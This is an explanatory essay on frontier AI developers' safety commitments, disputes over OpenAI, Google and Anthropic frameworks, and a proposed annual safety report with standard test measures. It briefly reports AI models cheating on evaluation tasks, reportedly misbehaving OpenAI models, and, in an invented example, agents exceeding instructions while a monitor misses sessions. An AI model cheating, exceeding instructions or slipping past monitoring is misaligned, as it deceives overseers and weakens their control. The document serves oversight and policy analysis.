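# Annual safety reports by AI developers, with standard measures and independent oversight

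## Company safety commitments and why critics call them weak

An annual safety report would describe, in a fixed format, an AI developer's risks, safeguards, incidents and compliance with its own safety rules. The proposal concerns frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. US state laws cover a company if it trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

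Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company tests for severe risks and what it does when a model crosses a stated threshold of dangerous ability. They usually release a system card (also called a model card) with each new model, describing its capabilities, the tests it went through and its safeguards. But each company writes its own framework, chooses its own tests and decides for itself whether it has kept its commitments.

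Critics have proposed various fixes, which together amount to yearly reports with standard measures and independent checks. Standard measures, with one definition and one test procedure for every company, would address promises too vague for anyone to tell whether a company broke them. Checkers the company does not control could verify whether it did what it promised, which outsiders mostly cannot see at present. Companies can also rewrite promises that become hard to keep, and a yearly report that keeps the same format would at least make those changes easy to spot.

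### How the promises arose

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies agreed to look for flaws in their own models by attacking them, which is called red-teaming, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The remaining commitments covered marking AI-generated content, reporting publicly on capabilities and safety, researching societal risks, and using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

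The White House commitments were short and loosely worded, and their scope changed between signings. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the July commitments covered models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September commitments covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Under the July wording, a company some way behind the leaders could have trained its strongest model yet without the commitments applying to it.

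In a second round of commitments, made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The idea for these frameworks came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a published policy by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies define thresholds of dangerous capability, eight state conditions under which the company would stop developing a model, and all twelve include provisions for revising the policy.

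Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company still decides what goes into its framework. Because these promises now have some legal force, their wording matters more than it did when a company that broke them risked only embarrassment.

### Sixteen companies, thirty questions

In an August 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues tried to measure how far the White House signatories had kept their commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, such as "report safety evaluations" or "insider threat detection program". For sixteen companies, that meant 480 judgements. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two authors separately scored each company on each indicator,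 recording a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%. That is a respectable rate for this kind of work, but they still disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs despite using the same rubric. The team names the ambiguity of the commitments as a core reason.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, all above 70%. Apple came last with 13%. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores.

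Model-weight security scored lowest of the eight commitments. Eleven companies scored zero, and none met all three of its indicators. The paper gives its average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. If the company scores are correct, only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies met at most two indicators each, which makes at most 10 points out of 48, or 20.8%. Third-party reporting, the promise to reward outsiders who find flaws, averaged 34.4%, with eight companies at zero. This is more surprising than the result for model-weight security, because a company has reasons to keep its security measures private but has to publicize a bounty to attract reports.

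A zero in this study means that the team found too little public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Wang and colleagues note that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof. Other scores overstate what companies did. Marking of AI-generated content got the highest average, 92.2%, largely because many signatories made no audio or image models and so passed by default. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company got credit for joining a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement that met the test for sharing it with the government.

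So the 53% is a somewhat generous measure of disclosure and should not be read as the share of promises kept, which nobody outside the companies knows. Because of the difficulty they had, the team recommends that governments write commitments that specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, fit them to the kind of company that signs, and require some public accounting, such as a report six months later on what the company did about each item.

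### OpenAI and the word "ambiguous"

The White House list was vague, probably either on purpose or because it was written in haste. Company frameworks are much more exact, so there might be fewer disputes over what they mean. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 is the best test of this so far.

It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating an attack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target. A table in the framework lists what each rating requires. For High cybersecurity, this includes security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers, and safeguards "against misalignment" for large-scale use of the model inside OpenAI. Misalignment here means that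 the model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or evading their monitoring.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without that last set of safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber capability comes together with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests or in the judgement of the company's internal experts. OpenAI had already made this point in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which added that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous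 and would clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

The framework gives this reading some support. Its cybersecurity row mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk that a model with both abilities could get past OpenAI's monitoring and undermine its control of every other danger. A separate table also ties a safeguards report on misalignment to long-range autonomy. However, the column that lists the required safeguards does not make long-range autonomy a condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online post from before the dispute, said that High cyber capability alone would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

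The critics have the better case on the text alone. OpenAI may well be telling the truth about what it meant, but it announced that meaning in the document that accompanied the model's release, and it chose the reading that required less of it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 lets a company change its plan as needed, so OpenAI could have amended the sentence before releasing the model.

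The system card also handles uncertainty inconsistently, a weakness that the argument over grammar tends to obscure. On cyber capability, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it took the cautious line and treated the model as High. On long-range autonomy, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test and relied on proxies, yet it took the lack of evidence as grounds to treat the ability as absent. The same card reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. The center's experts were using the model to look for software bugs, so this falls short of autonomy in the framework's sense, but it would still make a cautious assessor hesitate. OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which checks activity after the fact, would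 not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal risks.

Nobody was responsible for settling the question before release. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The same safeguard came up again in July 2026 in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), this time because OpenAI's models had actually misbehaved.

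### Google's updated Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, a week after the Codex release, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends more computing time on reasoning. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the case, drawing on the Midas Project's exchange with Google. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzle-solving, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

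The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said that additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. Seven days later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project concluded that the updated Deep Think had probably been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

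The evidence here is thinner than in OpenAI's case. The underlying model's identity is inferred from timing and scores, and the scores compare a slow reasoning mode with an ordinary one, so some of the jump may come from extra computation. Google's two answers could also both be true. The framework's wording, as Gallagher quotes it, is about conducting evaluations, and Google says it conducted them. If it did, it may have kept its promise completely. Outsiders can't tell, because Google published neither the additional tests nor their results, leaving only the spokesperson's statement. An auditor with access to Google's records could probably have settled the question quickly by checking which model was running and when its tests took place.

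### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic's critics object to its choices about which rules to make subject to the law and which to withdraw, but they do not accuse it of breaking a rule.

In its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to put a matching set of protections in place if a model reached a given level of dangerous capability, and to hold the model back if it could not. It called these sets of protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Many readers regarded this as the strongest promise any frontier developer had made. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding protections to them. The detailed promises stayed in the RSP, which the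 law does not cover.

Anthropic separates its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. Its announcement of the RSP's third version (Anthropic, 2026) lists the Frontier Compliance Framework among the public documents it uses to meet the new legal requirements, while the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) opens by calling itself a voluntary framework. One argument for this split is that a company that faces fines for every missed promise will promise less, so a modest legal document might leave room for a bolder voluntary one. This argument is less persuasive because Anthropic has revised the voluntary policy.

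Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares it with the earlier policy, which described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Version 3.0 drops that language. The stronger security standard, meant to stop state-backed thieves from taking model weights, is now a recommendation for the whole industry instead of an obligation for Anthropic. Anthropic also no longer promises that, once its models can do the work of a junior AI researcher, it will make a reasoned case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

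The loss is smaller than some headlines suggested. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, which guard mainly against help with chemical and biological weapons. The old pledge also had an exception. Since its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. In return for what it removed, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances.

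Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests could no longer show that a model was clearly safe or clearly dangerous, although it had expected clear thresholds. Governments had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the higher protections alone. Anthropic wrote that it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but that this would have betrayed the policy's intent.

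### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) makes the fullest argument for the change. Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the drafting of version 3.0. He wrote the post in his own name, not Anthropic's.

Karnofsky's central claim is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to judge its own models and protections too favourably. The company had to decide whether its model had crossed a capability threshold, and finding that it had crossed one of the upper ones would have been ruinous. These included substantial help to a state's weapons programme and a dramatic speed-up of AI research. Anthropic's leadership thought it reasonably likely that models would cross such thresholds within two years. People in the company understood the policy to require protection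 of the model weights against state-backed attackers at that point, and Karnofsky saw no way to build this in time except by halting development, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that the protections were on track. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it before it did.

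Karnofsky objects to binding a company in advance to pause alone, because of what he calls the grey zone. A company may lose the ability to show that a risk is low long before anyone can show that it is high. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in that interval would persuade nobody and appear to be raising a false alarm, while rivals treated the pause as an opportunity. He accepts that a lone pause might one day be the best way to raise the alarm.

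Karnofsky also argues from Anthropic's experience that the RSP worked when a target was hard but reachable. Robustness against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help) needed the cooperation of many teams with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have reached its present level without something like the RSP. The security target went less well, partly because staff disagreed about whether it required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky considers that goal unrealistic in the time available and the alternative unambitious. The still higher levels were so far out of reach that they created no urgency, only a choice between long shots and ordinary incremental work. He says such targets tempt people to satisfy the letter of a rule and to resent safety work in general.

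Version 3.0 therefore separates jobs that the old policy combined. The industry recommendations list what would make AI safe if every company did it. The roadmap sets goals that Anthropic thinks it can meet, with embarrassment as the main penalty for failure. The Risk Reports describe the risk as it is, and Karnofsky expects them to be more honest because no conclusion triggers a shutdown. On the pledge to pause, he maintains that a voluntary halt by one company was never a core aim, and that METR's first text on the subject already contained an escape clause. He accepts that Anthropic let people believe otherwise. He thinks regulators would be right to conclude that they cannot leave safety to the companies.

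Readers who had relied on the pledge objected. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was binding on the company. He argued that a company has not committed to pause under a condition if it can change that condition at any time. Karnofsky replied that his own earlier writing had always relied on regulation to bind companies. That seems a fair defence of Karnofsky, but it does little to defend Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, observes that Karnofsky, who now calls the commitments a mistake, was not at the company when it made them.

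Williams and Freund were critical at first but ended up mildly in favour. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an open retreat to a promise that the company would evade when it mattered. They remain uneasy that Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact in its reports, and that those reports get independent review only under narrow conditions.

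Karnofsky's account of the pressure is the most useful evidence here, because he felt it himself and had little to gain by admitting it. But it supports two different remedies. Anthropic removed the consequence, so that a finding of danger does less harm to the company. Another option is to keep the consequence and have someone outside the company make the finding. This would not solve the problem of competitors who never made the promise, but it would directly address the temptation to under-report. Version 3.0 reduces that temptation without removing it, because a company that publishes a finding of high risk still has to face customers, investors and regulators. Outsiders also currently have to take on trust Karnofsky's assurance that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls.

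Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports a July 2026 review by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Safety policies have to change because the technology changes so fast, and the changelog of Anthropic's policy lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026. But the company alone decides whether a given change is an improvement or a retreat.

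Lenient or ambiguous commitments limit what an outside audit could achieve by itself. Gallagher writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because Anthropic designed that document to be easy to pass. An auditor of the GPT-5.3-Codex release would have had to choose between two readings of OpenAI's table before checking any safeguards.

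## What an annual safety report would contain

An annual safety report would describe a company over a whole year, whereas a system card describes one model at its release. The report could therefore cover matters not tied to a single release, such as a model that only staff used or a promise that fell due in March. Every company would fill in the same parts in the same order each year. Nine parts would cover the disputes over company promises so far.

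| Part | What the company states | Evidence behind it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Every model in use that year, including internal ones, with dates | Deployment logs, training records | Public list; government gets details of unreleased models |
| Risk assessment | For each type of harm, how close the models came to the framework's threshold | Test results and test conditions | Public conclusions; fuller results to government |
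| Safeguards | Which ones ran on which models, and how they did in tests | Red-team records, error rates of filters | Public rates; working attacks stay out |
| Incidents | Number, severity, cause and repair | Incident files, logs | Public summaries; full files to government |
| Deviations | Each departure from the safety framework, with the reason | Dated approvals, internal messages | Public |
| Framework changes | Old and new wording side by side, with the reason | Version history | Public |
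| Weight security | The standard claimed, and any breach | Penetration tests, access records | Public summary; test findings to government |
| Release authority | Who can stop a release, and how often they did | Minutes, sign-offs | Public, except the minutes |
| Promises | Last year's with their outcomes, next year's with dates | The same records in both years | Public |

### From the list of models to the security of their weights

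The list of models has to include those deployed internally, because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for US federal law that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026, counts internal use as deployment on the grounds that models can become dangerously capable inside a company before anyone outside has access. The list should also say which model ran under which product name, and when. Google would then have had to say which model was behind the Deep Think update of February 2026.

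The risk assessment could start with ARI's list of harms: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and autonomy, which includes loss of control. The company would also state what it assumed wherever its tests were inconclusive. OpenAI made opposite assumptions about GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber capability and its autonomy, and in such a report it would have had to present both together and explain the difference.

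An annual report should also include a forecast. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety and Security Chapter* reproduces part of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign the Code estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. An annual report could print last year's estimate beside what happened, and after a few years readers would know whether the company's estimates tend to be accurate.

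The safeguards section would list the safeguards for each risk in the risk section. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that xAI had set numerical thresholds without specifying how crossing one would lead to protective measures. In a table of thresholds and safeguards, that gap would appear as an empty cell. The company should also confirm that the safeguards it tested were the ones it used, since a filter that did well in a March test may be running with looser settings by June.

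According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories of the EU Code already report incidents to the authorities using set fields: the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective action. An annual report would add totals and show whether the company took the corrective action it announced. System cards are a poor source of this information. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reports that the published cards it sampled don't mention any security or safety incidents that developers had fixed in the release.

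The report should also include near misses, which public databases of AI incidents leave out, as Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues noted in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). Companies would need to keep records before anything goes wrong, because information about what led to an incident is often scattered, and some of it may be gone by the time anyone notices.

The public section on the security of model weights can be short, since a list of unfixed vulnerabilities would help thieves. The company would name the standard it claims to meet, say who tested it, and report whether anyone had accessed or copied the weights without permission. Kolt and colleagues want companies to send complete reports on such breaches, including leaks by insiders, to governments, other developers and independent experts.

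### Exceptions, rewritten rules and the power to stop a release

For each deviation, the company would quote the rule, describe what it did instead, and give the dates when the exception was approved and when it ended. A company could also answer "none", which would be useful because it is a specific claim that a regulator can punish if it is false. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance.

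But OpenAI could have written "none" about GPT-5.3-Codex in good faith. So wherever a company's framework allowed more than one interpretation, the company should also state which one it relied on. In a fixed section of the report, these interpretations would be easier to find than in a system card note and harder to leave out, and an auditor would know which claim to test.

When a developer changes its framework, the report should quote the old and new wording. Under the EU Code, a developer keeps a changelog that records how and why its framework changed, with a version number and date, and METR's 2025 safety framework template includes a section for one. But a company's own summary of a change will probably be more favorable to the company than the wording itself. A side-by-side table of Anthropic's February 2026 revision would show the old pledge to hold back dangerous models next to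 an empty cell, with Anthropic's reasons below, so that readers could weigh those reasons while seeing what was removed.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to stop a release. The institute had already criticised Meta for this in 2025. According to the institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), signatories of the EU Code agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, and to assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the company. ARI and Anthropic want each company to name an officer responsible for its framework.

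An officer responsible for a safety document may have no power to delay a launch. The report should name the position that can stop a release, identify who can overrule that decision, and give the number of times each happened during the year. If a company has delayed no releases in three years, it may be very well prepared, or its safety officer may have no real power. The minutes of release meetings would help an auditor tell which.

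### What an empty row reveals

When developers choose their own format, a reader who can't find a topic can't easily tell whether the developer left it out or called it something else. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. Information about usage appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52 and training under 38.

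More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, while about 65% covered safety evaluation, often only in passing. The team then scored 50 models against a fixed, weighted list of items. Three language models voted on whether the public documents covered each item in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. The item on deceptive behaviour was worth four points per model, and developers missed 148 of the 200 points available, or about three quarters.

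These figures are rough. Most of the cards describe smaller models, and the best-known labs did much better, at around 80% overall. The language models also had only the pages a search tool found, so any page it missed would count as an omission by the developer.

The list itself has a bigger gap. It includes jailbreaks, cyber risk and energy use, but not incidents, weight security, internal deployment, deviations from a safety framework or the authority to stop a release. A developer could score 100% without disclosing anything about these missing topics. A fixed format reveals an omission only if its designers included a row for that item. The original 2019 model-card template has a similar fault. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that it has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

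Each row should contain one of four answers: a result, "not tested", "tested but withheld" or "does not apply". The company would have to give a reason for any answer other than a result. Without the "does not apply" option, companies get credit they haven't earned. For example, several companies that signed the White House commitments got credit for marking AI-generated images and audio even though they did not produce any.

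A report can be complete even if the model it describes is dangerous. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common structure for presenting published test results, leaves open whether any score is good enough, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction. An annual report would at least need to give the company's own threshold next to each result, and someone would still have to judge whether the threshold was sensible.

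### A missed promise, from one year to the next

At Larkfield, an invented developer, staff use AI agents to write and change the company's own software. In its first report, Larkfield promises that an automatic monitor will soon check nearly all of this work. The following May, its researchers adopt a new coding tool whose logs the monitor can't read.

| Entry | Year-one report | Year-two report |
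|---|---|---|
| Promise | By 30 September of year two, the monitor will check 95% of agent sessions that can change company code | Same wording, copied |
| Counting rule | All such sessions from July to September, whatever the tool | Same rule, copied |
| Result | 40% | 71% (2.13 million of 3 million sessions) |
| Outcome | Not yet due | Missed |
| Reason | None needed | 800,000 sessions ran in the new tool; the monitor missed another 70,000 during outages |
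| Harm found | None | A later search of saved logs found nine agents exceeding their instructions; two cases appear under incidents |
| Who decided | Head of security owns the promise | Head of research approved the tool in May, over the objection of the head of security |
| Next step | Extend the monitor to all tools | 95% by 31 March; until then, only two teams may use the new tool |

If Larkfield leaves out the new tool, its result becomes 2.13 million out of 2.2 million sessions, or 97%, which meets its promise. In a free-form document, it could truthfully publish that figure as its coverage of "supported tools", and few readers would ask about the others. The copied wording and counting rule prevent this. Larkfield can still mention the 97% to show that the new tool accounts for most of the shortfall, but only after reporting the 71%.

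An auditor can check the number of sessions against the logs and the explanation against the record of the May decision. That record shows that Larkfield knew about the gap four months before the deadline, which makes the miss look worse than a technical delay would. Readers might still disagree about whether the new tool was worth it.

Larkfield will be tempted to promise only 75% next time. In Holden Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic, targets worked when they were hard but reachable, and a company that fears embarrassment will tend to choose easier ones. The report format can't prevent this, but anyone with both reports could see the target fall from 95% to 75% and would expect an explanation.

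### Public, confidential and withheld versions

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed an early scheme for who should see what. Details of development and deployment, such as training methods, computing resources and upcoming training runs, would go only to governments. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would go to governments, other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive its competitors' reports only if it contributed its own, which would give companies a reason to take part. They also wanted companies to report cases in which internal safety procedures had failed or the company had not adopted them, an early form of the list of deviations.

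Their scheme has no version for the general public, and an annual report would need one. All the versions should use the same numbered rows, so that the public can see where something is missing. Anthropic's proposal would let a company remove trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would compromise public safety or the model's security, as long as the company identified and briefly justified each removal in the public version. If the government held the full text, it could check whether the justifications were true.

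Trade secrets and dangerous knowledge need different treatment. A government office can keep a company's plans for its next training run safe with ordinary precautions, but a working method for getting a model to help make a pathogen is dangerous wherever a copy exists. Kolt and colleagues recognise that criminals could intercept reports and that the intended recipients could misuse them. They suggest that a developer might tell only some government agencies about dangerous capabilities.

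Even so, under their biosecurity appendix, other developers and outside experts would receive a good deal of information, including test results on whether a model can explain how to acquire or make a pandemic pathogen. It seems reasonable to share the finding that a model can do this, but the transcript that shows how should stay out of every version of the report. A company could keep it in a secure room for approved inspectors to read, and the report would then give only the finding, the inspectors' names and the date of their visit.

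The boundaries will sometimes be unclear. A new alignment technique, an example from Kolt and colleagues, is a safeguard that other developers could learn from but also part of what makes the model capable. They also suggest removing company names from damaging reports before competitors and experts see them, while still letting governments know which company filed each report. Removing names could work for a shared collection of near misses, although readers might guess the company from the tests it ran. An annual report has to name the company because it exists partly to hold that company to its promises.

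Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to report test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. They propose safe harbours, rules that would protect companies from legal liability arising from their reports. The EU Code offers milder protection, stating that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. ARI would grant no immunity for compliance, but would bar regulators from penalising a company for a truthful disclosure alone.

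ARI's rule seems better for an annual report, because a company should not escape liability for an accident by describing it. The rule allows private lawsuits that draw on a company's disclosures, so companies would still have some reason to withhold information.

### Whether a year is too long

An obvious objection to an annual report is that AI changes too fast for it. In *GPT-4 led in ECI far longer than any other model* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models using an index built from more than 50 benchmarks. It found that the top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. A report on one calendar year, published the next spring, might mostly describe models that the company had already replaced.

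The 17 changes somewhat overstate the turnover. Epoch counted any increase in the index as a change of leader, even when the difference was within the margin of error, and some models overtook others from the same company, such as OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini. A change of leader is also weak evidence of whether any particular company's risks have grown.

Epoch's data list at least six Anthropic models released between 24 November 2025 and 9 June 2026: Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5. With an annual report alone, the public would wait months for a safety account of most of them.

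Supporters can reply that an annual report need not be the only one. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues left open whether a date or a capability threshold should trigger a disclosure, and whether governments should receive disclosures more often than other developers. ARI proposes several schedules at once. Developers would publish a system card when they released a model, issue risk reports at regular intervals, and report safety incidents promptly to the government. ARI also borrows two forms from US financial regulation, the quarterly 10-Q and the 8-K, which listed companies file after important events. Developers would file disclosures every quarter and within four business days of discovering a material change.

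Those filings would include the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work in each category of research, and the share of the resulting output that a human examined. ARI prefers such figures because an auditor can check them. Companies could supplement these figures with their own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' time the AI had replaced. They would also state in each filing whether people could still review the work properly and intervene before it fed into further research.

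This answers only part of the objection, because the quarterly and four-day filings cover only the automation of AI research and development. If a company discovered in February that its model could help build a biological weapon, the four-day rule would not apply. The company's own framework, subject to federal minimum standards, would determine when it told the government. The filings would also be confidential, with public summaries only for the category on safety, evaluation and oversight.

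ARI singles out automated research because it could speed up every other risk and advance faster than the government updates its standards. That is a good reason to start there, but news of a sudden jump in a model's ability to attack computer networks would also be out of date by the next annual report. To fully answer the objection that annual reports are too slow, quarterly figures and prompt notices would have to cover other harms too.

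If companies also filed faster reports, the annual one could concentrate on what takes a year to see, such as whether fixes worked, whether a company kept its promises and how its rules had gradually changed. It could also list the year's earlier filings and correct any that proved wrong. ARI would protect companies that find and fix their own errors in good faith. A yearly comparison would make even Anthropic's more frequent Risk Reports easier to follow.

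If a company decides when a change is "material", it also decides when the four days begin. ARI leaves the measurement rules to the regulator, which could set a numerical trigger, such as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of research computing that runs without human direction.

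## Measures taken from tests of models

Test scores would make up much of the risk and safeguards sections of an annual report. Readers can compare two companies' scores only if both companies gave their models the same tasks under the same conditions. They can compare one company's scores from year to year only if it kept the test the same, or at least said what it changed.

A score used as a standard measure needs a named version of the tasks, a fixed procedure, a margin of error, and a statement of how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability (elicitation). Some decision should also depend on the score. For example, the company might have to add safeguards or hold the model back if the score reaches a set level.

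### How the same model gets different scores

Results on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long software jobs, show how much a test's version and procedure can matter. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published in July, ranked Grok 4.5 first of six models with 29.0%, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with 26.0%. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published a month later, put Opus 4.8 at 48.8% and ranked Grok 4.5 last of eight with 29.4%. The August results came from version 1.1 of the test, with each competitor run in its own developer's software. Either change could have caused the reversal, and the cards don't show how much each contributed.

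Safety scores vary in the same way. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of expert questions about virus experiments that have gone wrong. Grok 4's score on it is 60% in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and 55% in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The first score covers only questions without images, and the second card does not mention such a limit, which may explain the gap. While preparing the first card, xAI also discovered that its earlier results on refusing forbidden requests covered only the English prompts in a six-language test.

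A model's score also depends on how much thinking it is set to do. On EEBench, a test of circuit design, xAI got 53% from Grok 4.6 at one thinking setting and 60% at the next one up. If a company had set a danger threshold of 55% on such a test, the model would have crossed it at the second setting but not the first.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raised the estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR had already warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher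 figures show the effect of the scoring rule but are weak evidence of the model's actual time horizon. The scoring rule for an annual report should be fixed in advance, and the report should give the share of runs with cheating separately, because a tendency to cheat is itself a risk.

A model's score can also depend on the harness, the software that passes the task to the model, manages its memory and carries out its actions. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. Astra got 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare Astra with other models.

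Both scores are useful in an annual report. Readers need the score from the common harness to compare companies. A company deciding whether a model is dangerous should use the highest score anyone has obtained, because criminals will use whatever set-up works best.

### Fitting the requirements to each kind of test

Three kinds of test would supply most of the figures. Dangerous-capability evaluations assess whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. Safeguard tests measure how well the product resists people who try to misuse it. Behavioural tests measure how often a model deceives people or takes unauthorised actions.

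| What to state | Dangerous capability | Resistance to misuse | Deception and unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task version | Named question set, partly secret so that models can't train on it | Named set of forbidden requests and languages, plus newly invented attacks | Named scenarios, with any revisions |
| Procedure | Tools, harness, treatment of cheating | Same filters and instructions as in the product | Instructions to the model, tools, grader |
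| Effort | Thinking setting, attempts per task, safeguards off | Attackers' skill, hours and access | How strongly the scenario pushes the model to misbehave |
| Uncertainty | Error range, and a warning that true ability may be higher | Number of trials and failures | Error range, and how often the model noticed the test |
| Decision | Score that requires stronger safeguards | Failure rate, or ease of attack, that delays release | Rate that stops release or internal use |

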